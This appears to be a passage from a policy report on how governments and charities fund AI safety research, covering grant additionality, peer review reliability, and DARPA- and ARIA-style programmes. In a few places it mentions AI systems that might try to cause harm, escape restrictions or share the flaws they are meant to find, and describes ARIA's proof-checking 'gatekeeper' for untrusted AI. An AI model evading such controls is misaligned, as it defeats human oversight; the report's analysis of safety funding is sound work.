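Each previous award also cut a grant's effect on a company's patents by about 20%. If that reduction compounds, a company with three earlier awards gains only about half as much as a first-time winner. Among larger companies that won many awards, public money seemed to crowd out private investment.

These results are encouraging for a programme that gives modest first grants to small, new teams with little money, but they don't support paying a frontier developer that can already raise billions. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that the energy awards also stimulate related innovation by other firms. The results depend, however, on somebody being willing to invest once an idea has been shown to work. A safety method that no customer will pay for may remain dependent on grants however well it works.

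### Medical grants and company patents

Most AI safety grants go to universities and non-profits rather than companies, so research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may be a better comparison. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied how NIH grants affected patenting by drug and biotechnology companies.

They also used the cutoff in NIH funding. Scientific committees score applications, and each NIH institute funds its applications in order of score until its budget runs out. Some research areas happen to have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it, so they receive slightly more money than expected. The researchers treated this extra money as random and then looked for later patents that cited papers from the grants.

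They also searched for patents that cited no NIH work but were in closely related science, where a loss would appear if public research had caused companies to abandon their own projects. After accounting for any such loss, an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. A safety funder that looks for results only in the topic it funded may therefore miss many of them.

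Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210% on public research outside defence. Together with the NIH results, this makes it hard to believe that public research money mostly replaces private money. This evidence is weaker for a new field without an industry waiting to use the results. Drug companies want new biology because it helps them develop medicines they can sell, but AI companies may not want a proof that their monitoring method fails.

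Howell and four colleagues studied the reverse case, in which federal funding for university researchers fell and private funders paid for part of the work instead. They followed people employed on grants at 22 universities. After a cut, a researcher was twice as likely to appear as an inventor on a patent, but only about half as likely to found a high-tech company. Researchers also published less, especially basic research. Howell and her colleagues attribute part of this to contracts that gave private funders control over the results.

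The formula for additionality doesn't count the benefit of publication. If a company would have paid for a safety study anyway, q is 1 and a public grant adds no research. But the company might have kept the study to itself, whereas a public funder can require publication. For research that could embarrass a developer, publication may be most of the benefit of public money.

### What safety researchers are short of

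Money adds little research if researchers lack something it can't quickly buy. In AI safety, that might be people, computing power or access to models.

**Trained researchers** take the longest to produce. The share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, a 2025 paper by Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues for the Computing Research Association. The association wants more federal money for its field, but the trend makes Goolsbee's problem more serious for universities, which have to compete with company salaries.

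How much research a grant adds therefore depends on where its researchers come from. If it draws someone from a developer's safety team to a university, the research may only move. It adds more if it draws someone from work on making models more powerful, or from another science, as with the two Alberta statisticians funded through CIFAR. Grants to established safety researchers are more likely to push up pay. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) sets out the underlying choice. An ordinary grant increases demand for researchers, while a doctoral studentship increases the supply, though too slowly to help in the next two years.

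**Computing power** is easier to buy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic says that demand for computing has historically exceeded its capacity. When capacity is short, a public purchase takes it from another buyer, but that buyer was probably serving customers or training a more capable model, so the purchase still adds safety research. Public safety programmes are also too small to affect chip prices much, whereas they could easily affect the pay of a few hundred specialists.

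**Access to models** often doesn't depend on money. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internal workings, but the most capable models usually belong to companies that only let outsiders send requests and read the answers. Taufer and colleagues note that these companies have little incentive to help potential competitors. A university team with three good researchers and plenty of computing time still can't examine the inside of such a model unless its owner agrees. More money won't help that team, but an agreement negotiated by the funder might.

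Applications are only a rough guide to which of these is scarcest. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than grants, but some applicants may have had other offers, and others may have lacked the skills. A funder could learn more by contacting the best unsuccessful applicants a year later. If most had done the work anyway, q is high. If they had money but were still waiting for a model or a researcher, the funder is offering the wrong thing.

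### What charities would have funded

The charities in this field care about safety for its own sake, so if a public grant covers a project they would have funded, they are likely to spend the money on other safety work. If a British grant pays for a project that Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since 2025) was about to fund, the field loses little as long as the charity has another good project to support. If good projects are scarcer than money, the charity may keep the money for later, and the public grant will have added almost nothing for now.

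Public funders can reduce this risk by choosing work that charities find difficult. A government can keep a laboratory stable for many years, or link research to security information that charities can't see. It can also fund teams unknown to the few people who advise the charities. Copying the charities' judgement would save effort but raise q.

Joint funding makes it harder to calculate how much research a grant adds. Suppose the government and Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, each put £500,000 into a £1 million project that neither would have paid for alone. Both can truthfully say the project depended on them, but if each reports £1 million of added research, their combined total is £2 million, twice the real amount.

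The OpenAI Foundation is a special case because it is the non-profit that controls OpenAI and has a large stake in the company. It could fund a great deal of safety research, and a government has little reason to duplicate most of it. But the foundation may not fund work that would probably delay OpenAI's own products, so q is probably low for that work even if the foundation is generous in general.

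### If AI systems do the research

AI systems can increasingly do parts of alignment research, such as writing code and running experiments. This weakens Goolsbee's objection, since a grant that buys computing time instead of salaries puts less upward pressure on pay. But it also makes researchers more dependent on access to the best models, and the research still needs people.

Suppose a researcher spends eight days running an experiment and two days checking it. In a working year of 200 days, she completes 20 experiments. If an AI system runs them for her, she can check 100, however fast the system is. If she trusts the system less than she trusted herself and spends four days checking each result, she can check only 50. Once running experiments takes little of researchers' time, a grant adds more by paying for people who can judge the results, or for better ways of checking them, than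 by paying for more experiments. DARPA has made such checking one of its AI Forge challenges.

Automation probably also raises q for research whose results are easy to score. A developer with its own models and chips can run thousands of such experiments more cheaply than a university can, and some will improve its products. Grants would then add most where success is hard to define, or where someone independent needs to set the test and keep the answers from the developer. Independence matters even more if the AI system doing the research might share the flaw it is meant to find.

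Deciding when to fund research also becomes harder. If AI will make an experiment ten times cheaper in two years, a funder could save a lot by waiting. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, which is a reason to hurry. A sensible funder might delay routine experiments while paying now for the tests and training that later work will need.

### Other ways to get the research done

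A grant makes up for the benefits that a company can't collect. Other policies deal with other parts of the problem.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but a weaker one when the damage could exceed what they own. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that this limit is the main problem. The largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim, though some start-ups might not, and Trout thinks competition for customers distorts companies' decisions at least as much as the limit does. Liability also doesn't stop rivals from copying research, so each company still has a reason to wait for another to do it.

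**Compulsory insurance** could solve that problem if developers had to insure each other. They would jointly own the insurer, so it would gain from research that made accidents less likely at any of them. America's nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a body that inspects plants and shares good practice, and a plant must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, nevertheless says that public grants "remain essential". An insurer has no reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that has no bearing on the products it insures.

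Requiring every AI developer to spend a share of its computing power on safety research addresses the race directly, because all developers have to give up something at the same time. A legal requirement would also be harder to drop than a voluntary promise. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had then secured on alignment over four years, and later disbanded the team working on the problem.

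Gan asks whether the extra computing should come from customers or from research on more capable models. He starts with 50% of computing going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Taking computing from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers. Taking it from customers does less harm if they would have more than about 64% of all computing once capability research is finished. If customers could not use many of the freed chips, capability research should contribute too.

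In one scenario, giving up services worth about two months of normal use reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan assumed the starting risks, so these numbers are not forecasts. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. A method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more capable, and a company with a quota to fill will want to count it as safety research. The quota also leaves the company in charge of the research and doesn't require it to publish.

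**Tax credits** reduce the cost of research without asking officials to choose projects. David and colleagues note that companies are likely to use them for projects that pay off soon, which least need help. Howell and others found that US state tax credits for start-up investors increased the number of investments by about 18%, but not the number of new high-tech companies or jobs. A small reduction in losses had little effect on professional investors hoping for a huge success. Tax credits are also of little direct use to universities and charities that pay no tax on profits.

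Public laboratories can do work that requires secrecy or a long-term relationship with developers. A company may let one government institute test an unreleased model even if it would refuse to let many universities do so. Running a laboratory also helps the state keep the expertise it needs to make rules. But a laboratory such as AISI recruits from the same small group of specialists, so how much research it adds depends, as with a grant, on what those people would otherwise be doing.

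### The 2026 calls for help, and the case for rules

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

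The letter's premise was that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* pointed out that the letter did not ask for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the reason for turning to government was that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much ground to its competitors.

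It is unclear whether "support" in the request means money, diplomacy or law. Some of the tools look like good candidates for grants. Gan notes that inspectors could use chip monitoring to check large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A better method for doing so would have few commercial buyers, and it would be useful to a developer mainly if its rivals had to submit to it too, so q is probably low here.

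Other proposals from 2026 rely less on public money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of computing power reserved for safety research and for customers. Amodei has argued that developers should use the time gained by slower development to work on safety.

These proposals raise the objection that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay to make a private company's product safe. Drug companies pay for trials of their own medicines, and an AI developer that can raise billions could pay for its own tests. Governments can also act without a research budget. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

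The objection is persuasive for grants to frontier developers, especially for work that a regulator could require, but much less so for independent research. The officials who restricted GPT-5.6 needed some way of judging what it could do, and a law can't require a test that nobody has invented. Medical research also draws on both company and public money. Azoulay and colleagues report that drug companies paid for 37% of American medical research in 2008, while the NIH paid for 28%, mostly for basic science. A similar division in AI would have developers pay to test their own models and the public pay to develop better tests.

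Developers could also pay for that public research through a levy. Gan cites the economist Charles Jones, who has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A levy would answer the complaint about taxpayers while leaving the choice of projects to someone outside the industry. But it could also crowd out private research. If a developer paid £10 million and then cut £4 million from its own safety research because it felt it had done its share, total safety funding would rise by only £6 million.

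## How review panels choose, and why they pass over risky projects

Most funders choose projects with the help of a peer review panel, a group of researchers who score proposals and advise the funder on which to support. Panels are fairly good at rejecting weak proposals but much worse at ranking strong ones. They also tend to give low scores to very unusual ideas, which is a problem for a funder hoping for a rare breakthrough.

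### From 800 proposals to 60

The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 won funding. That is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. Most rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had the least to read.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. If all 800 applicants used their full allowance, reviewers had almost a million words to read in the week AISI's timetable gave them. AISI planned for its Research Sponsors to both review these applications and later advise shortlisted applicants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment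 Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Reviewers judged each proposal on AISI's five criteria, which include relevance and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal needed a clear method and a realistic timetable and budget to count as feasible, and had to go beyond small improvements to existing work to count as innovative. The team also had to show a track record.

A proposal had to pass all five tests, so a huge potential benefit could not make up for doubtful feasibility. Outsiders can't tell how strict each test was because AISI's guidance contains no numerical scale or weights. If the tests are independent, a proposal with a 90% chance of passing each one has a 59% chance of passing all five. If its chance of passing the feasibility test drops to 50%, its overall chance falls to 33%, whether it promises a small improvement or a solution to the whole problem.

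How much this hurts risky work depends on how reviewers define feasibility. A strict reviewer could call a project unfeasible if it aims to solve a problem and will probably fail. But a project can also aim to find out whether an idea works, which may be feasible even when the idea is unlikely to succeed. In one of the winning projects, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. It may not work on large models, but the team can still run the test.

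The shortlisting rule may also have favoured safe choices. UK AISI told applicants that it would shortlist proposals by their likelihood of winning funding at the second stage. Under that rule, a reviewer should reject a strange idea they love if they expect the later panel to dislike it.

At the second stage, expert reviewers assessed the full proposals and a moderation board considered them. This board was probably the Selection Board Panel described in AISI's earlier documents, which was to decide what to fund. AISI did not name the reviewers in its announcement or say how many there were. It had told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits, and that a large budget would not count against a proposal that justified it. AISI planned to give rejected applicants no individual feedback, so a team with an unusual idea might never learn whether the reviewers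 had found an error in it or simply disliked it.

The final selection depended on money as well as merit. According to the AI Security Institute, the first round awarded over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost about £45 million. The original £15 million would have paid for only 33, so nearly half of the winners may have been funded only because partners added money after the launch.

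AISI welcomed newcomers to alignment, and the winning projects draw on fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. But both men hold named professorships, and AISI had warned career changers that it was less likely to approve applicants who couldn't show that they had delivered work in the field. AISI picked these projects to illustrate the range of its awards, so they may not be typical. They show that the panel was willing to back unfamiliar subjects, but it is harder to tell whether it was as willing to back unknown people.

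### What a score predicts

The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to show whether the panel chose well, so the best evidence comes from American medical research. At NIH, one to three reviewers first read and score each application. The panel drops roughly the bottom half without discussion. It discusses the rest, and every member votes. NIH averages the votes and converts the result into a percentile, where 0 is best and 100 is worst.

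In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They wanted to know whether panels could see anything in a proposal that wasn't already obvious from the applicant's CV, so they compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, previous grants, experience and institution.

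Review panels' scores seem to have added some information about which NIH-funded projects would succeed. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten points) produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The gap was even larger for the most influential work, with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. But the few proposals that officials funded despite very poor scores also did better than those scores implied, which is a point in favour of letting an expert official overrule a panel.

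Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH seldom funds anything worse under its recent budgets. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, and guessed that the grant with the better score was the more cited, they would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

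The choice of sample explains part of the disagreement. Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, and telling a good proposal from a mediocre one is easier than ranking two good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to identify the top 2% and the weaker proposals but not rank those between 2% and 20%, where funders usually have to set the cutoff. Even the apparent success with the top 2% might partly reflect fame, if well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations.

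The two results are also closer than they look. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44. But the standard deviation was 574, so grants ordinarily differ by far more than 44 citations. On these figures, scores would explain less than 1% of the variation even in the full sample. A 15% improvement in the average would matter to a funder with thousands of grants, but the scores barely help it decide between two good proposals.

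Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust citations for the year of the award, and the number of citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. They think this may have created some of the correlation they found, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Differences between fields could also have hidden some of the panels' skill. More importantly, neither study covers rejected proposals, so if panels turned away the strangest ideas, those ideas aren't in the data.

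The Alignment Project's final panel probably faced the harder kind of decision, because it had to choose 60 proposals from a shortlist that already excluded seven out of eight applicants.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 cancer research proposals under a copy of NIH's review procedure. The scores that two reviewers gave the same proposal were no closer than the scores they gave different proposals. But all 25 proposals had eventually won NIH funding, so they were a very select group.

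Looking only at the best proposals makes reviewers seem worse than they are. Researchers often measure reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. If the proposals' quality varies as much as the reviewers' errors do, reliability is 0.5. If quality also follows a bell curve, its variance among the best tenth of proposals is only about 17% of its variance in the whole pool. Reliability within that tenth is therefore about 0.14, even though the reviewers make the same errors.

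Reviewers agree more across a broader set of proposals. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability at the four funders ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, which is moderate but below the 0.75 that researchers commonly describe as good. Hand-picked subject experts agreed slightly less than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would do little to reduce it. Clearer criteria and more structured forms might help, but probably only a little.

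Adding reviewers also helps. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score and k is the number of reviewers, the reliability of their average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer's score (r) was 0.26. At that level, three reviewers would have a combined reliability of 0.51, and it would take nine to reach 0.75. Other studies have found values of r between 0.17 and 0.37. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that across this range, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

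Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81 to 82% of the time when it was poor, but only 33 to 35% of the time when it was among the best. This is partly because the funding threshold was near the top of the scale, as it is at most competitive funders, so a small difference between two enthusiastic reviewers could put them on opposite sides of it.

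Some programmes report much better agreement between reviewers. The European Union's Marie Curie Actions, which fund researchers, usually assign three experts to each proposal. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, the experts' scores were already close before they met to discuss them. Scores were generally high, however, which may partly explain the agreement. Agreement doesn't help the funder choose if all three reviewers give nearly every proposal 90 out of 100.

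### Lower scores for unusual ideas

Random disagreement among reviewers would make selection partly a matter of chance, and a funder could reduce the role of chance by paying for more reviewers per proposal. Adding reviewers won't correct a bias against novelty if most of them share it.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such a bias by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who the applicants or the other reviewers were, and applicants didn't know who was reviewing them. At this first stage of the competition, applicants submitted ideas rather than full plans, so the reviewers' task was similar to judging AISI's expressions of interest.

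Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Closeness lowered scores by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, a large effect given that the standard deviation of scores was about 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. In a simulation that relied on the closest experts, proposals moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. The researchers think experts give lower scores because they notice more flaws. The results didn't fit the alternative explanation that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

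Highly novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount. But only the most novel proposals were penalized. Among fairly conventional ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

This second result is less certain because the researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They tested several other explanations but could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers' judgement would be right on average.

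A funder may want some of those proposals anyway, because their results vary more. In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 across all scientific fields. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Highly novel articles had less predictable results. They were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, but more likely to be among the 1% most cited in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

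Slow recognition of unusual work is a problem for any panel that judges people by their recent record. AISI asked applicants for five earlier pieces of work and a link to a professional profile, such as a Google Scholar page. A researcher who published something unusual three years ago may look weaker on that profile than one who steadily improved a popular method. Wang and colleagues studied published articles, so their data also omit highly novel projects that were never funded or published.

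### A safe project and a long shot

Consider two projects that cost the same. Project A will certainly produce a benefit of 10. Project B has a 2% chance of producing a benefit of 1,000 and will otherwise produce nothing, so its expected benefit is

0.02 × 1,000 = 20

B is worth twice as much on average, but a panel that scores projects by their most likely result will prefer A. For example, five reviewers might each give A 7 out of 10. Four of them give B 3 because they rightly expect it to fail, as it does 98% of the time. The fifth is excited by B and gives it 10. B's average is 4.4, so the panel chooses A.

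The choice looks different to a funder that can pay for 50 projects. Fifty A projects produce a total benefit of 500. Fifty independent B projects have an expected total of 1,000, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

There is still a 36% chance that the whole programme produces nothing, which would be hard to explain to taxpayers. Expanding the programme to 150 independent B projects would reduce that chance to 5%.

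But the projects may not be independent. For example, all 50 might try to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, with only a 20% chance that anyone can do this. If it is possible, each project has a 10% chance of finding out how. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, and the expected total is still 1,000, but the chance of at least one success falls from 64% to 20% because there is an 80% chance that the task is impossible and every project fails. Their successes may also overlap, since a second solution to the same problem is usually worth less than the first.

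The 2% must also be an honest estimate. B is better than A only if its chance of success is above 1%, and reviewers can't reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by reading a proposal. A programme of fifty projects would have no successes 36% of the time if each project had a 2% chance, and 78% of the time if each had a 0.5% chance, so a programme with no successes is only weak evidence that the applicants exaggerated.

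| What is true of the 50 B projects | Chance of at least one success | Expected total benefit (50 A projects produce 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% chance each | 64% | 1,000 |
| Independent, but only the first success has any value | 64% | 636 |
| All depend on one premise that is 20% likely | 20% | 1,000 |
| All depend on that premise, and only the first success has any value | 20% | 199 |
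| Independent, but the real chance is 0.5% each | 22% | 250 |
| Independent, but a success is worth 100 | 64% | 100 |

The last row is a particular problem for a grant programme because applicants write their own descriptions of what success would be worth. If panels rewarded large promised benefits and nobody could check them, most applicants would soon promise large benefits. A genuine B project is worth 20 on average, but an exaggerated one, whose success would be worth only 100, is worth 2. If the panel can't tell them apart, it should back B only if at least 44% of such proposals are genuine. If only one in ten is genuine, the average B proposal is worth 3.8, and the panel is right to choose A.

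Some of the caution that frustrates ambitious researchers is a reasonable response to claims that reviewers can't verify. Caution is less reasonable when an applicant offers a cheap early test of whether the idea has any promise. Funders have tried to get around panels' caution by choosing among sound proposals by lottery or by letting one expert official choose and stop projects.

### Why safety panels have a harder job

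Alignment is a small field, so it is hard to find enough reviewers. By the Norwegian team's range of 6 to 15 reviewers per application, AISI would have needed between 606 and 1,515 reviews for its 101 full proposals. If each person reviewed 15 proposals, as in the medical school experiment, that would have taken between 41 and 101 people. Many of the obvious candidates had probably applied for grants themselves, or worked for an applicant or for one of the AI companies in the coalition. Using reviewers from those companies would also raise a separate question about industry influence.

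Reviewers from neighbouring fields can fill some of the gap, but they may judge differently. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers further from a subject gave higher scores, and the evidence suggested that close experts were better at ranking the best proposals. If each proposal goes to only a few members of a mixed panel, an applicant who happens to get mostly close experts is at a disadvantage. A funder can reduce this problem by giving every proposal the same mix of reviewers, or by comparing each reviewer's scores only with that person's other scores.

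Alignment researchers also disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes two challenges: preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. A reviewer who expects highly capable systems to escape any restrictions may see work on the first challenge as a distraction. Another may feel the same way about the second because they doubt that anyone will solve it in time. These reviewers could agree on every technical detail of a proposal and still give it very different scores.

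Averaging two reviewers' scores favours proposals that neither objects to. A theoretical project that gets 10 from one reviewer and 3 from the other will average 6.5 and lose to a routine project that gets 7 from both. A board can correct for this by deliberately funding some work from each school of thought. AISI's board may have done so, given the range of subjects among the winners, but AISI hasn't explained how it balanced them.

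The list of priorities can also favour some applicants before anybody scores a proposal. AISI describes some subfields in much more detail than others, and says this largely reflects what it and its collaborators have worked on, not what matters most. It encouraged proposals on other topics and referred applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Even so, applicants in a well-described subfield had an advantage, because they could see which problems AISI already recognised as relevant.

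AI safety research has no agreed measure of success. The charity Schmidt Sciences writes in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy", and compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy. Li and Agha could check NIH's scores against citations and patents, which are imperfect measures but related to what a medical funder wants. A safety funder could also count citations, but a widely cited method may not make any system safer.

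Reviewers of AI safety proposals have difficulty improving their judgment because they may never find out whether a method prevented an accident. Someone who has judged medical proposals for 20 years can look back and see which treatments reached patients. Without that kind of feedback, a safety reviewer has little basis for deciding whether applicants who claim a 2% chance of an enormous benefit, past or new, are being honest.

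## Funding methods built for high-upside projects

A funder that wants to support high-risk, high-upside projects can take the decision away from a panel that averages reviewers' scores, or it can change when it pays. Funders have tried at least six such methods, mostly in medicine and energy. Two AI safety programmes, ARIA's Safeguarded AI in Britain and AI Forge in the United States, now use versions of some of them.

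### One official with a budget

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years at a time and gives each a budget and a technical goal. The managers decide what research to call for, pick the teams, visit them, and move money away from those that stall. Outside experts may review the proposals, but only as advisers. DARPA pays teams in instalments tied to milestones, so a manager can stop a strange project about a year after starting it.

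Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, studied how this model spread from DARPA to other US agencies, including ARPA-E, which funds energy technology. They argue that it suits research with a practical mission, in a technology young enough to improve quickly, and in a field where obstacles keep good ideas from reaching users. Much AI safety research fits that description, but pure theory fits it less well, because a manager can't set a sensible milestone for a proof that nobody knows how to begin.

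Managers seem to choose differently from panels. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined ARPA-E's internal records and found that its managers often passed over proposals with higher average scores for ones that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was very keen. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), the same researchers followed ARPA-E projects after selection and described how managers changed milestones, budgets and end dates as results came in.

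Both studies show that managers used their powers as intended, but not that they chose well. ARPA-E did not fund a separate set of the panels' favourite projects for comparison. The best study of outcomes is small. In 2020, Goldstein and three colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean energy start-ups. The funded companies patented more than either group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other start-ups.

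DARPA's reputation rests on successes such as the network that became the internet, which people remember more easily than cancelled programmes. The model also depends heavily on the judgement of each programme's manager, whose blind spots affect the whole programme. In a field as small as alignment, almost any qualified manager will have a favourite approach and friends among the applicants.

### How ARIA moved £18 million

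Britain modelled its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) partly on DARPA. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, and will finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan was to get useful work out of a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The system would propose an action, such as a new schedule for a power grid, and supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps the risk of harm below an agreed limit. A separate, much simpler program, the "gatekeeper", would check the proof before the action went ahead.

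This approach relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Suppose engineers want to know that a grid controller always returns the grid to a stable state after a disturbance. They can't simulate every disturbance, but they can prove stability by finding a quantity that, like stored energy, falls at every step until the grid is stable. Finding such a quantity for a controller built from a neural network is very hard, so an AI system does the searching. Checking it takes far less work, and people need to trust only the checker and the description of the grid. If that description is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the real grid is stable. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI* that as more is checked, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions that people write.

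ARIA planned to fund three kinds of work: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. It had set aside £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for machine learning. In late 2025 it dropped the machine learning work and moved the money to the tools.

Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gives two reasons. First, general-purpose models had improved faster than ARIA expected when it wrote the plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that broadening the toolkit would therefore achieve more than investing in specialised systems to use it. Second, international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so Ammann now aims to make society more resilient instead.

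ARIA also changed the applications. It had assumed that developers might not openly release dangerous "dual-use" AI, which can do harm as well as good. It now considers that assumption false. It cancelled a planned second call for projects in physical systems such as supply chains and turned to cyber security, where it thinks the need is most urgent. A new call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them. The existing projects will run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extending a few of the best. One existing team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

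The programme manager model is meant for cases like this. If a panel had awarded the £18 million as a four-year grant, it probably could not have stopped the team from finishing work that general models had overtaken. ARIA also kept its promises to teams already working on the tools, whose contracts and objectives stayed the same, but the change hurt researchers who were preparing for the cancelled call.

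However, only ARIA has judged its decision so far, and a programme that can replace its goal never has to report missing one. The 2024 plan treated gatekeepers as a way to limit the danger from advanced AI itself. Verified software would make banks and power grids harder to attack, but it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Someone could agree with all of ARIA's reasoning and still record that the original aim failed.

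ARIA wrote its first plan in early 2024 and abandoned the machine learning part less than two years later. If models keep improving at their current rate, the new plan will need at least one more revision before the end of 2027, and most of the money will be gone by then.

### Paying people for longer

A funder can also avoid judging risky projects by choosing researchers and letting them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints biologists for renewable terms, which lasted five years in the 1990s. Its reviewers look at what a scientist has done and might do next rather than a detailed plan. The first renewal review is fairly lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get money to wind down their laboratories. By contrast, a standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to win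 without preliminary results.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but worked mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the prizewinners so that their earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists went on to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also moved into new subjects more often.

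They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their total output rose by about as much, so the proportion of flops hardly changed, while the proportion of top papers rose by roughly 40%. That would be a very good result for a funder of long shots.

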